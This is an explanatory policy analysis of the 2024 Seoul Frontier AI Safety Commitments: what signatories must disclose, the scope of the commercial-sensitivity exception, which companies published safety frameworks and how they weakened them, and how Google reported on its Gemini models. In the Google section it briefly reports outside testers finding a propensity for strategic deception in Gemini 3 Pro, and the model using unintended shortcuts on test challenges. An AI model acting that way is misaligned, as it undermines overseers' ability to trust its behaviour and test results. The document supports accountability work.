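# Transparency duties and the commercial-sensitivity exception in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

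## What the signatories promised to disclose

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies about how they will manage severe risks from their most capable models, and how open they will be about it. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists the sixteen companies that first agreed to them. Nine have their headquarters in the United States (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two in South Korea (Naver and Samsung Electronics), two in the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), and one each in Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu.ai). The total rose to 20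 on 7 February 2025, when the UK government added the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, as the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported.

The Seoul meeting followed the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists three documents that governments agreed at Seoul: a declaration by leaders, its annex, and a ministerial statement. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries and the European Union agreed in the ministerial statement to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons. The company commitments, which two governments announced, are separate from these documents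 and contain undertakings only by the companies.

The opening passage describes the commitments as voluntary. For *AI Seoul Summit*, a news report from the time, Computer Weekly asked the UK technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson gave no date and answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, claimed in the press release that companies "will provide transparency and accountability on their plans to develop safe AI". In the same release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promises but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

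AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the full text, has an opening passage and eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Paragraphs I to V fall under Outcome 1, which covers risk management. In them, signatories promise to assess risks across a model's life, define the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, and specify what they will do if a model reaches them. In extreme cases, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promise to keep investing in their ability to do all this.

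Outcome 2 covers accountability within the company. In its only paragraph, VI, signatories commit to adhere to paragraphs I–V, including by reviewing their "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and assigning roles, responsibilities and resources. The paragraph mentions no one outside the company, whereas under Outcome 1 companies should consider external evaluators' results and trusted actors have a say on thresholds. Outcome 3, which contains paragraphs VII and VIII, covers informing outsiders. Under it, a company's approach should be "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments".

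### The main terms

The commitments define frontier AI as general-purpose AI that is highly capable across many kinds of task and at least matches the most advanced models. Every duty applies only to frontier models. The threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so an unchanged model that met the definition in May 2024 may no longer have met it a year later. No outside body decides which models qualify.

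A safety framework is a company's published document on how it assesses severe risks from its frontier models and what it will do about them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a research non-profit that works on model safety, dates the first framework to September 2023, before the summit. Its December 2025 version counts twelve companies with a published framework.

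A threshold is the point, set by the company, at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted in December 2025 set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Whichever they choose, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but the commitments do not specify who should be able to make that assessment.

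A model report describes one model's capabilities, the safety tests behind its release, and its safeguards, whereas a framework covers a company's frontier models in general. Companies call these reports model cards, system cards or risk reports. None of these names appears in the commitments, and the closest they come to requiring such a report is an item in the opening passage's list of best practices.

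Public accountability exists when outsiders can learn what a company decided, check it against what the company promised, and impose consequences for a breach. Openness alone is not enough. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise states that transparency "in itself does not guarantee accountability or redress", but adds that public disclosure makes accountability much more likely because governments, media, civil society and academic researchers can all use the information. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, describes how outsiders could check a company's conduct. Before training, the company states which internal and external teams will test the model, and with what support. After training, and again at release, outsiders compare that statement with what the company did.

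### The duties

Nine passages in the commitments call for disclosure by signatories. The words "They will" apply to all eight numbered paragraphs, but several sentences within them use the weaker "should".

| What signatories disclose | Place in the text | Operative words | Addressee | Deadline | Exception attached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety framework focused on severe risks | Opening passage | "undertake" to demonstrate "by publishing" | The public, by implication | The AI summit in France, February 2025 | No |
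| Changes of approach, with reasons | Opening passage | "will provide transparency" | The public, through "public updates" | None | No |
| Thresholds, mitigations, and the process for a model that reaches a threshold | II, III, IV | "will" set out or articulate | None named | None of its own | Not here, but VII covers implementation of these paragraphs |
| How the company chose its thresholds, with examples of intolerable situations | II | "should" | None named | None of its own | Not here, but VII covers implementation of this paragraph |
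| The implementation of I–VI | VII | "will" | The public | None | Yes |
| More detailed information that the company cannot share publicly | VII | "should still share", "as appropriate" | Trusted actors, including home governments or an appointed body | None | No; this duty covers what stays unpublished |
| How outsiders take part in assessing risks, the framework and adherence to it | VIII | "will" explain "how, if at all" | None named | None | No |
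| Capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use | Opening passage, best practices | "affirm their commitment" to "publicly report" | The public | None | No |
| Information sharing, with no content specified | Opening passage, best practices | "affirm their commitment" to "work toward" | None named | None | No |

The commercial-sensitivity exception appears only in paragraph VII, which commits signatories to public transparency on how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, except to the extent that openness would add to the risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information and do harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit". How a company should weigh those words is open to interpretation, but their placement limits what the exception covers. It can cover the details of a risk assessment under paragraph I, or arguably the reasoning behind a threshold under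 paragraph II, because paragraph VII concerns the implementation of both. It does not cover the opening passage's promises to publish a framework, explain changes, and report capabilities and limitations, or anything in paragraph VIII, which falls outside the range "I-VI". On this wording, a company could not cite commercial sensitivity as a reason for publishing no framework at all, although it might cite it for withholding particular passages.

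The duty to publish a framework is the only disclosure duty with a date, but it is easy to overlook because it is not in the numbered paragraphs. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the signatories as having signed "eight safety commitments", which matches the eight numbered paragraphs but leaves out this duty.

The four late signatories joined the official list on Friday 7 February 2025, and the Paris summit began the following Monday. The commitments contain no separate deadline for companies that joined later, so on a literal reading these four had three days to meet the summit deadline.

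The wording is weakest where outsiders most need detail. Companies "will" set thresholds, but they only "should" explain how they chose them. They "will" be publicly transparent, but they only "should" share what they withhold with trusted actors "as appropriate", which lets each company decide when and how much to share. A company that involves no outsiders complies with paragraph VIII by saying so, though that disclosure is still useful to readers.

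Paragraph VII also has no list of contents. Belfield drew one up for a single part of it, the assessment of risks before and during training. His list of what companies could share, publicly or with trusted partners, includes:

- the expected start and end dates of training and the expected amount of computing power;
- a description of the training data, for instance how far it includes biological sequences;
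- the expected capability level and whether it will approach a threshold;
- the location, ownership and energy source of the computing cluster;
- the security measures around the training run;
- the teams that will test the model, with their resources and the time they will have.

The Seoul text does not require companies to publish any of these items, so two signatories could disclose very different amounts and both claim to have been transparent about implementation.

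The best-practice items leave out parts of the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reproduces some of those commitments. They said public reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted", including tests for dangerous capabilities as far as a company could responsibly disclose them. The Seoul item on public reporting covers capabilities, limitations and domains of use, but does not mention safety evaluations. The 2023 promise on information sharing also referred to a "forum or mechanism" through which companies could exchange news of emerging risks, such as attempts to get around safeguards. The Seoul item refers only to working "toward information sharing" and names no forum or partner. A signatory could therefore meet both items without publishing any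 safety test results, and any claim that it owes the public such results has to rest on paragraph VII, where the exception applies.

### Who receives the information and who checks it

A home government is the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. The US government is OpenAI's home government, the French government is Mistral AI's, and the Chinese government is Zhipu.ai's. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit and announced the commitments, is not the home government of any of the 20 signatories, although the press release lists the London laboratory Google DeepMind beside Google. A British body that wants unpublished information from an American company must therefore qualify as a trusted actor on some other basis.

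The commitments do not define "trusted actors". The phrase appears in paragraph II, where trusted actors give input on thresholds, and in paragraph VII, where they receive information that is not made public. Both paragraphs name home governments after the word "including", so a company may add others, such as a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests models or reviews safety claims). Paragraph VII also mentions an "appointed body". In another press release from the summit, the UK government said that developers would take input on thresholds from governments and from AI Safety Institutes, the public bodies that study and test frontier models. This supports counting the institutes as trusted actors, but it is a government's interpretation and not part of the commitments.

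Belfield uses cybersecurity to show how disclosure could be split between the two audiences. A company could tell the public whether its protections are good enough to fulfil its commitments, and tell its home government which recognised security level it has reached and by what measures. The government could then use those details to test the company's public claim. However, the commitments give the government no right to demand the details and do not oblige it to report whether it received them.

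All of this holds for the text after the four additions. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists one update since publication, dated 7 February 2025 and described as adding organisations to the list. In April 2025, Wilhelm's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) quoted the exception in the same words as the copy AGORA collected in September 2024.

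The commitments give no one the job of receiving complaints, checking compliance or imposing sanctions. Paragraph VIII comes closest, since it covers the part outsiders play in assessing whether a company adheres to its own framework, but it does not require any outside involvement. Under the commitments alone, checking was left to the journalists, researchers and officials who chose to do it, and they could penalise a company only through embarrassment or political pressure. In the UK government's press release, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that, as far as its author could tell, people paid almost no attention to what the existing safety documents of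 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said, or to whether the companies followed them. Legislators have since begun to fill part of the gap, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that new laws increasingly treat the frameworks as external accountability mechanisms and build them into reporting requirements.

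## Publishing a safety framework and explaining its changes

A signatory's first duty is to publish a safety framework. Outsiders need it for every later check because it contains the promises with which they compare the company's conduct. The opening passage of the Seoul commitments describes it only as "a safety framework focused on severe risks". The numbered paragraphs have to supply more detail, and paragraph VIII, in the full text that AGORA reproduces, links the framework to them by referring to a company's "safety framework (as described under I-VI)".

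### What a framework must contain

On that reading, the framework must cover the undertakings in paragraphs I to IV, which are risk assessment, thresholds, mitigations, and a procedure for a model that reaches a threshold. A framework without any thresholds does not fulfil the duty, although one that only leaves out how the company chose them is weaker but still does.

The law firm Freshfields took a similar view in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, writing that each company's published framework would outline the thresholds and the steps for staying below them. The UK government gave a looser summary at the close of the summit, announcing that developers would publish frameworks on how they will measure the risks of their models. A document that covered only measurement would match that summary but omit most of what paragraphs II to IV require.

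A safety framework is easiest to recognise by its conditional promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* defines such frameworks as documents in which developers "pre-commit to safety measures conditional on crossing specific dangerous capability thresholds". A statement of general practice describes what a company does now, such as which committee reviews a new product. Even if the statement is accurate and detailed, a reader cannot use it to predict what the company would do if a test showed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

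IBM and Samsung are the hard cases. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what signatories have published, describes IBM's document as a summary of existing AI governance practices and not a framework for managing severe risks. If that description is right, IBM fails both parts of the test, because its document has neither the required subject nor the conditional form. Samsung's document is called an "on-device AI Safety Framework", and METR also lists it apart from the others. Models that run on a phone or a household appliance are usually much smaller than the most advanced ones, so the commitments hardly apply to the models Samsung's framework covers.

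The duty to publish is addressed to the companies by name, has a deadline, and includes no exemption for a company that has yet to build a frontier model. Samsung could argue that it has no such model and therefore nothing to report, and the commitments give this argument some support because they use "model" only to mean a frontier model. But a company without a frontier model could still state in advance which capabilities would oblige it to act. METR has drafted an example framework for "pre-frontier" AI that such a company could adapt.

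METR's list makes the line between companies that have published a framework and those that have not look sharper than it is. The list includes Cohere's document, although METR found no capability thresholds in it and no conditions for halting development or deployment. The document covers risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. Some of these are grave harms, but few are the large-scale dangers that most other frameworks address. METR notes that Nvidia's document also emphasises risks in particular domains of use. METR also says that listing a document does not endorse its substance, so its total shows how many documents were published and not how many companies fulfilled the duty.

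### Who published one, and when

Twelve of the 20 signatories have a framework in METR's list: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google (through Google DeepMind), Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six have none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two are IBM and Samsung.

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. An edition of METR's list compiled after the four late signatories joined has eleven. In that edition, xAI's framework was still marked as a draft, and Nvidia was among the companies without a framework. xAI replaced its February draft with a final version in August 2025, six months after the deadline. A draft describes what a company is considering, which falls short of the commitments because signatories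 undertook to "demonstrate how they have achieved" responsible development.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, produced the first scorecard, the Seoul Commitment Tracker. It graded the sixteen original signatories against a deadline of 10 February 2025, and the Midas Project announced the results nine days later. Ten companies had failed to fulfil every component of the promise in public. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete even among companies that had published frameworks, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

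Of the ten companies that failed, six had probably published no framework, since six of the original sixteen still have none in METR's list. The other four or so had probably published something but missed a component. Meta and xAI, both of which the Midas Project named as falling short, fit this second group, and they would have passed a scorecard that checked only whether a document existed. The UN's telecommunications agency mentions the tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, but the tracker did not lead the remaining companies to publish their frameworks.

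Nvidia has since published a framework, which raised METR's total from eleven to twelve by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study that the non-profit SaferAI was still working on in February 2026, lists the same six companies as having published nothing despite their commitments. The most recent check, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, covers only two of the six, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), and neither had published a framework.

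These companies cannot easily argue that writing a framework was too difficult. METR's example drafts are available to anyone, and Chinese developers have had a domestic template since July 2025, when the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released a framework for others to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks, which is close to the structure that paragraph II requires. The companies cannot rely on the commercial-sensitivity exception either, because it does not cover the duty to publish a framework.

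### The 2026 index and its Seoul indicator

The June 2026 evidence comes from the Summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the fourth published by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit. It compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected public documents, press reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew. They used absolute standards and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

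One indicator covers whether a company signed the Seoul commitments, whether it published a framework, and how far it has put the framework into practice. According to the institute, Anthropic and Meta had substantially implemented their frameworks, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs. Z.ai and Mistral had signed but not published a framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not signed.

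The indicator is good evidence of whether a company has published a framework, because anyone can check the company's website. It is much weaker evidence of whether the company has implemented that framework. Anthropic's entry is based on its own survey answer, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. xAI did not return the survey in 2026, but its framework is still listed as "in progress". To find out whether a company follows its framework, outsiders need the evidence in reports on particular models.

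The grades also show no penalty for breaking the promise. In the domain on safety frameworks, Z.ai and Mistral, the signatories without a framework, received a D- and an F. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which had promised nothing, received the same two grades. Z.ai also matched Alibaba Cloud, and Mistral matched DeepSeek, in the domain on information sharing, which contains the Seoul indicator. That indicator is only one of ten in its domain, so the experts may have penalised the broken promise and rewarded something else.

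Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies give a framework to the EU's AI Office. Giving a framework only to a regulator would not satisfy the Seoul commitments, because their opening passage requires companies to publish it.

### What the published frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI studied what the twelve published frameworks oblige their authors to do. Its researchers assessed each one against 65 weighted criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions of equal weight:

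- risk identification, which includes the search for dangers that nobody has yet described;
- risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds and the level of risk a company will accept;
- risk treatment, which covers security, safeguards and monitoring;
- risk governance, which covers responsibilities, audit and openness.

Each company received a score on each criterion, from 0% if its framework did not mention the matter to 100% if it met the highest possible standard. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all 780 results. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". The researchers excluded model reports and research papers because those may record what a company did once rather than what it has promised to keep doing.

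The following table combines SaferAI's overall scores with METR's December 2025 findings on three elements that correspond to paragraphs II and IV.

| Signatory | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | SaferAI's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
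| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the twelve frameworks have all three elements, and those six also take the top six places in SaferAI's ranking (Microsoft shares its score with Amazon). The two organisations used different methods, so their agreement lends some support to both assessments. G42's third place calls for caution because SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, as the study discloses.

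The median score was 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. This counts against the claim that firmer promises are impossible, although a provision that suits one company may not suit another, and an ambitious promise is easier to write for a model that is far from a threshold.

A company can score low without breaching the commitments, because SaferAI's criteria include items that are not in the Seoul text, such as an executive risk officer, a central risk function and an internal audit. Paragraph VI of that text leaves the form of internal governance to each company. The results for thresholds bear more directly on the commitments. Thresholds fall under risk analysis and evaluation, where the median score was 17% and even a combination of the best provisions reached only 39%. No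 company scored 25% or more for defining the risk it will accept in terms that an outsider could verify. The frameworks generally use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Thresholds worded this way hardly meet the Seoul expectation that it be possible to assess whether they have been breached.

The wording of a promise often determines whether outsiders can check that a company has kept it. Naver promises to evaluate its models every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. A reader who had the evaluation dates could tell whether Naver had kept to that schedule. Google DeepMind states that its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) and its mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company would be consistent with that statement whether or not it updated them. OpenAI's framework leaves all final decisions to its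 leadership, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, so OpenAI could release a model against internal advice and still comply with the framework.

Some thresholds depend on what other companies' models can do. Meta's applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a threat scenario. If a competitor has already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model may no longer meet the condition, even though the danger to the public remains. An outsider would have to know what every comparable model can do before judging whether Meta had crossed its threshold.

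SaferAI concluded that the frameworks may be more useful to companies managing their own risks than to outsiders trying to hold them to account. Discretionary wording makes it hard to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. The researchers accept that some flexibility is reasonable while the science is uncertain, and that independent audits could make up for loose public wording by verifying what a company does. They also accept that their method gives a low score to a company with strong internal practices but a brief framework. For public accountability, that score is fair because the company has given the public little to check.

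### Explaining changes

All twelve frameworks provide for their own revision, so their promises in 2026 may be quite different from those of February 2025. Under the opening passage of the commitments, signatories' approaches "may evolve", and when they do, companies "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". An update therefore has to be public, disclose the change, and give reasons. Replacing the old version with a new one meets only the first requirement, because readers cannot see what has changed unless they kept a copy.

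Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them, so the researchers could compare the wording. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to letting external testers examine its safeguards, but the August version dropped that commitment. xAI also replaced "would" with "may" in several places, and changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to a statement that it "may" do so. The final text omits specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. SaferAI adds that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's threshold for cyber capabilities. The timing does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, but a published explanation would have let outsiders judge the company's reasons.

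Google DeepMind made quieter changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, "e.g. 2x", relative to 2020–2024 rates. Version 3.0 refers to "historical rates" and gives no figure. Version 2.0 also named three internal councils that took part in decisions, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". The company also allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it would add little to the risk competitors' models already pose. But some revisions broadened the framework, and the Future of Life Institute credits the company with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models.

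SaferAI found no clear justification for the changes that weakened xAI's and Google's frameworks. It notes that such a change may be legitimate, for instance if the company learned that its original threshold was badly set, but without a change log an outsider cannot tell whether the company corrected a mistake or backed away from its commitment. The update duty exists to let outsiders tell the difference, so weakening a commitment without explanation is a sign that a company has failed to meet the duty. On SaferAI's evidence, both xAI and Google fell short of it.

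### The Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's February 2026 revision is a harder test because the company gave its reasons while weakening a central promise. METR lists nine versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and five date from February 2026 or later. In version 2.2, the last before the change, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise did not depend on an agreement with anyone else.

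Version 3.0 removed this unilateral commitment and made the pause generally conditional on competitors' positions. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 2.2 already included a similar qualification, which allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, on the ground that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

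The argument for such a condition is that a pause by one careful company achieves little if less careful ones carry on. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gave a related warning in 2025 that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Critics cited by SaferAI reply that such conditions can lower standards everywhere. If each company measures itself against its competitors, the first to relax its safeguards gives the others a reason to follow, and none of them breaks its own policy.

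Anthropic published extensive reasoning with the new version, and SaferAI cites the case as evidence that companies can revise a framework openly. Judged only by the wording of the update duty, Anthropic complied, because it publicly announced and explained the change. The opening passage does not limit the duty to improvements or require the reasons to be convincing.

The reasons may not release Anthropic from its Seoul commitments. Paragraph IV commits signatories, in the extreme, to abandon a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. It contains no exception for a company whose competitors are close behind. A framework in which a company reserves the right to continue under those conditions is hard to reconcile with this commitment, even if the company never uses the right.

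Anthropic can find an answer in the text of the commitments. The approaches that "may evolve" are those "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include the promise to stop in paragraph IV. On this reading, a signatory may revise any of them as long as it explains itself. But two phrases in the same passage suggest a narrower reading. The approach that may evolve is a company's approach "to meeting Outcomes 1, 2 and 3", which implies that the company still intends to meet them, and the first outcome is effective management of risk. The passage also gives a ground for revision, "the evolving state of the science". A new discovery about how to measure a dangerous capability would be such a ground, but a competitor's speed would not, because it is a fact about the market.

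The better reading is that publishing reasons satisfies the duty to explain but does not change the obligation in paragraph IV. A signatory that no longer accepts the promise to stop should declare that it is withdrawing from that part of the commitments, rather than leave readers to infer it from a revised company policy. Even this reading constrains companies only to a limited extent, because each company sets its own thresholds. Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause and raised the level of risk at which it applied, and the effect on its conduct might have been much the same. Anthropic instead changed the promise openly, which at least let outsiders know what they had lost.

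The public reaction was critical but had little visible effect. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quoted the reviewers' charge that the companies were "moving the goalposts". The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change. It also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify, and none of the companies offered to go first. In the institute's index, Anthropic kept its C+ from the previous winter, and its B- for safety frameworks was the highest among the nine companies.

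## Reporting how the framework was applied to a model

Outsiders can learn from a published framework how a company intends to make decisions about its models, but not how it decided about any one of them. A framework that a company published in February 2025, for example, cannot contain the results of tests on a model it finished a year later. Paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments addresses this gap by committing signatories to public transparency "on the implementation" of paragraphs I to VI, which mostly require work on particular models. In the text that AGORA reproduces, companies promise to assess risks before deployment and to monitor "how close a model or system is" to breaching a threshold. They also promise to have processes for going ahead with a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold.

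The better reading of paragraph VII is that signatories owe the public information about each frontier model but may choose the form. One report could cover several models, provided that a reader could follow the decision on each. Paragraphs II and IV require a company to compare an actual model with a threshold and act on the result, and a general account of implementation, such as a description of its testing team and review committee, would leave out how it did this. The wording gives some support to the view that a general account is enough, since paragraph VII names no document, sets no deadline and does not mention individual models.

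### What an outsider needs to follow a decision

On 5 February 2025, five days before the Paris summit, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute released *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025). The paper summarised current thinking among companies, governments and researchers on how to write a framework, and divided a framework into three core areas: risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. A model report can follow the same division, but it has to present findings rather than the plans a company sets out in its framework.

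Readers of a risk assessment need to know which version of the model the company tested, and when. Companies often keep training a model while they test it, so results from an earlier version describe the released model only if little changed in between. Readers also need to know which version of the framework applied, because companies revise their thresholds. Finally, they need the results, how far those results were from the threshold, and enough about the method to interpret them.

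How far a model is below a threshold matters because two companies that both report a model as "below the threshold" may have left very different margins. Some companies build in a buffer by acting on a warning sign well before the threshold, in case the next model improves faster than expected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks differ in their thresholds, in how often companies run evaluations, and in the buffers between evaluations and thresholds.

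Outsiders need evidence of how well a model's safeguards work, such as how often skilled testers got past them. A list of safeguards is not enough, because the same entry could refer to a filter that stops nearly every dangerous request or one that stops half of them. The company should also state how much risk it believes remains with the safeguards in place, since paragraph IV makes that remaining risk the test for going ahead.

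To assess governance, readers need to know who approved the release and why. Paragraph VI commits companies to assign roles and responsibilities, and a report can show whether the person or committee responsible under the framework made the decision. If the report also gives the reason, outsiders can check whether the company applied its own rule or made an exception.

### Google's full report and its summary card

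Google publishes two kinds of document on severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*, a web page about its framework, directs readers to safety reports for the "full results from our evaluations" and to model cards for a summary. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is a 25-page full report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card for the next model in the series, came out three months later and gives its results on severe risks in a single table.

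Google calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets an alert threshold below each one as the buffer. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model developed before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level.

| What the reader needs | Gemini 3 Pro, full report (November 2025) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, model card (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Final version for cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research; a "similar earlier version" for misalignment, outside testing and the full set of weapons tests | With or without the Deep Think reasoning mode; no statement on whether it was the final version |
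| Dates of the tests | None | None |
| Version of the framework | 3.0 | None |
| Results | Scores and methods for each domain | A few sentences for each domain, with some scores |
| Distance from the threshold | Whether the model reached the alert threshold and the critical level; no numerical value for either | The same |
| Safeguards | Types of safeguard; no success rates | A statement that Google continues to deploy them |
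| Remaining risk | No separate estimate | None |
| Who decided | Google's "internal decision making processes" | None |
| Reason for release | The model reached no critical capability level | None beyond the results |

The full report is strongest on results. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It disclosed that the model found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11, but counted them as solved because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them without the shortcut. Google also reported an unflattering finding by outside testers, who saw "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at acting unnoticed. The report gives both the finding and Google's interpretation,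 so readers can disagree with the interpretation.

Google also published the conditions of its cybersecurity tests, which affect the scores considerably. It counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of N attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving the challenge is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model that succeeds in 3% of attempts would have about a 26% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and about a 90% chance in 75. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts, compared with 10 to 30 for its Gemini 2.0 models, and it warns that results from different generations are not strictly comparable.

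These details also let outsiders find mistakes they could not have noticed in a summary. Google says comparison is difficult partly because Gemini 3 Pro was given more attempts than prior generations, but the appendix lists 100 attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than Gemini 3 Pro had. If anything, correcting this error strengthens the finding that the newer model improved.

In the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google refers readers to the older Gemini 3 Pro card under ten headings, including training data, known limitations, acceptable use, and risks and mitigations. For more detail on the severe-risk evaluations and safeguards, it refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro report. That report, published in November 2025, describes the methods Google used before and gives scores for Gemini 3 Pro, but contains no results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

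Such references are a problem because the two models differ substantially. According to the card, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. After a gain of that size, the older model's limitations are a poor guide to the newer one's. Reporting limitations is also one of the best practices that signatories affirmed at Seoul. Some of the card's text seems to be left over from earlier documents, since a footnote to the table comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro describes a comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

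The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run its framework tests "but we don't get details". This is slightly too harsh, because the card contains several previously unpublished scores. But the card explains none of the methods behind those scores, so the complaint is fair about what readers can check.

### Signs of weak reporting

A report is weak when it gives a conclusion without the results behind it, because readers have to take the conclusion on trust. In its judgement on biological weapons, Google considered a randomised controlled trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which tested whether language models help novices with physical laboratory work. Such trials are valuable because written tests are an uncertain guide to what people can do in a laboratory. Google disclosed that the trial used an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and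 that the results were preliminary. But it gave no figures from the trial, and wrote only that its evidence as a whole, including the trial, did not indicate a severe increase in harm.

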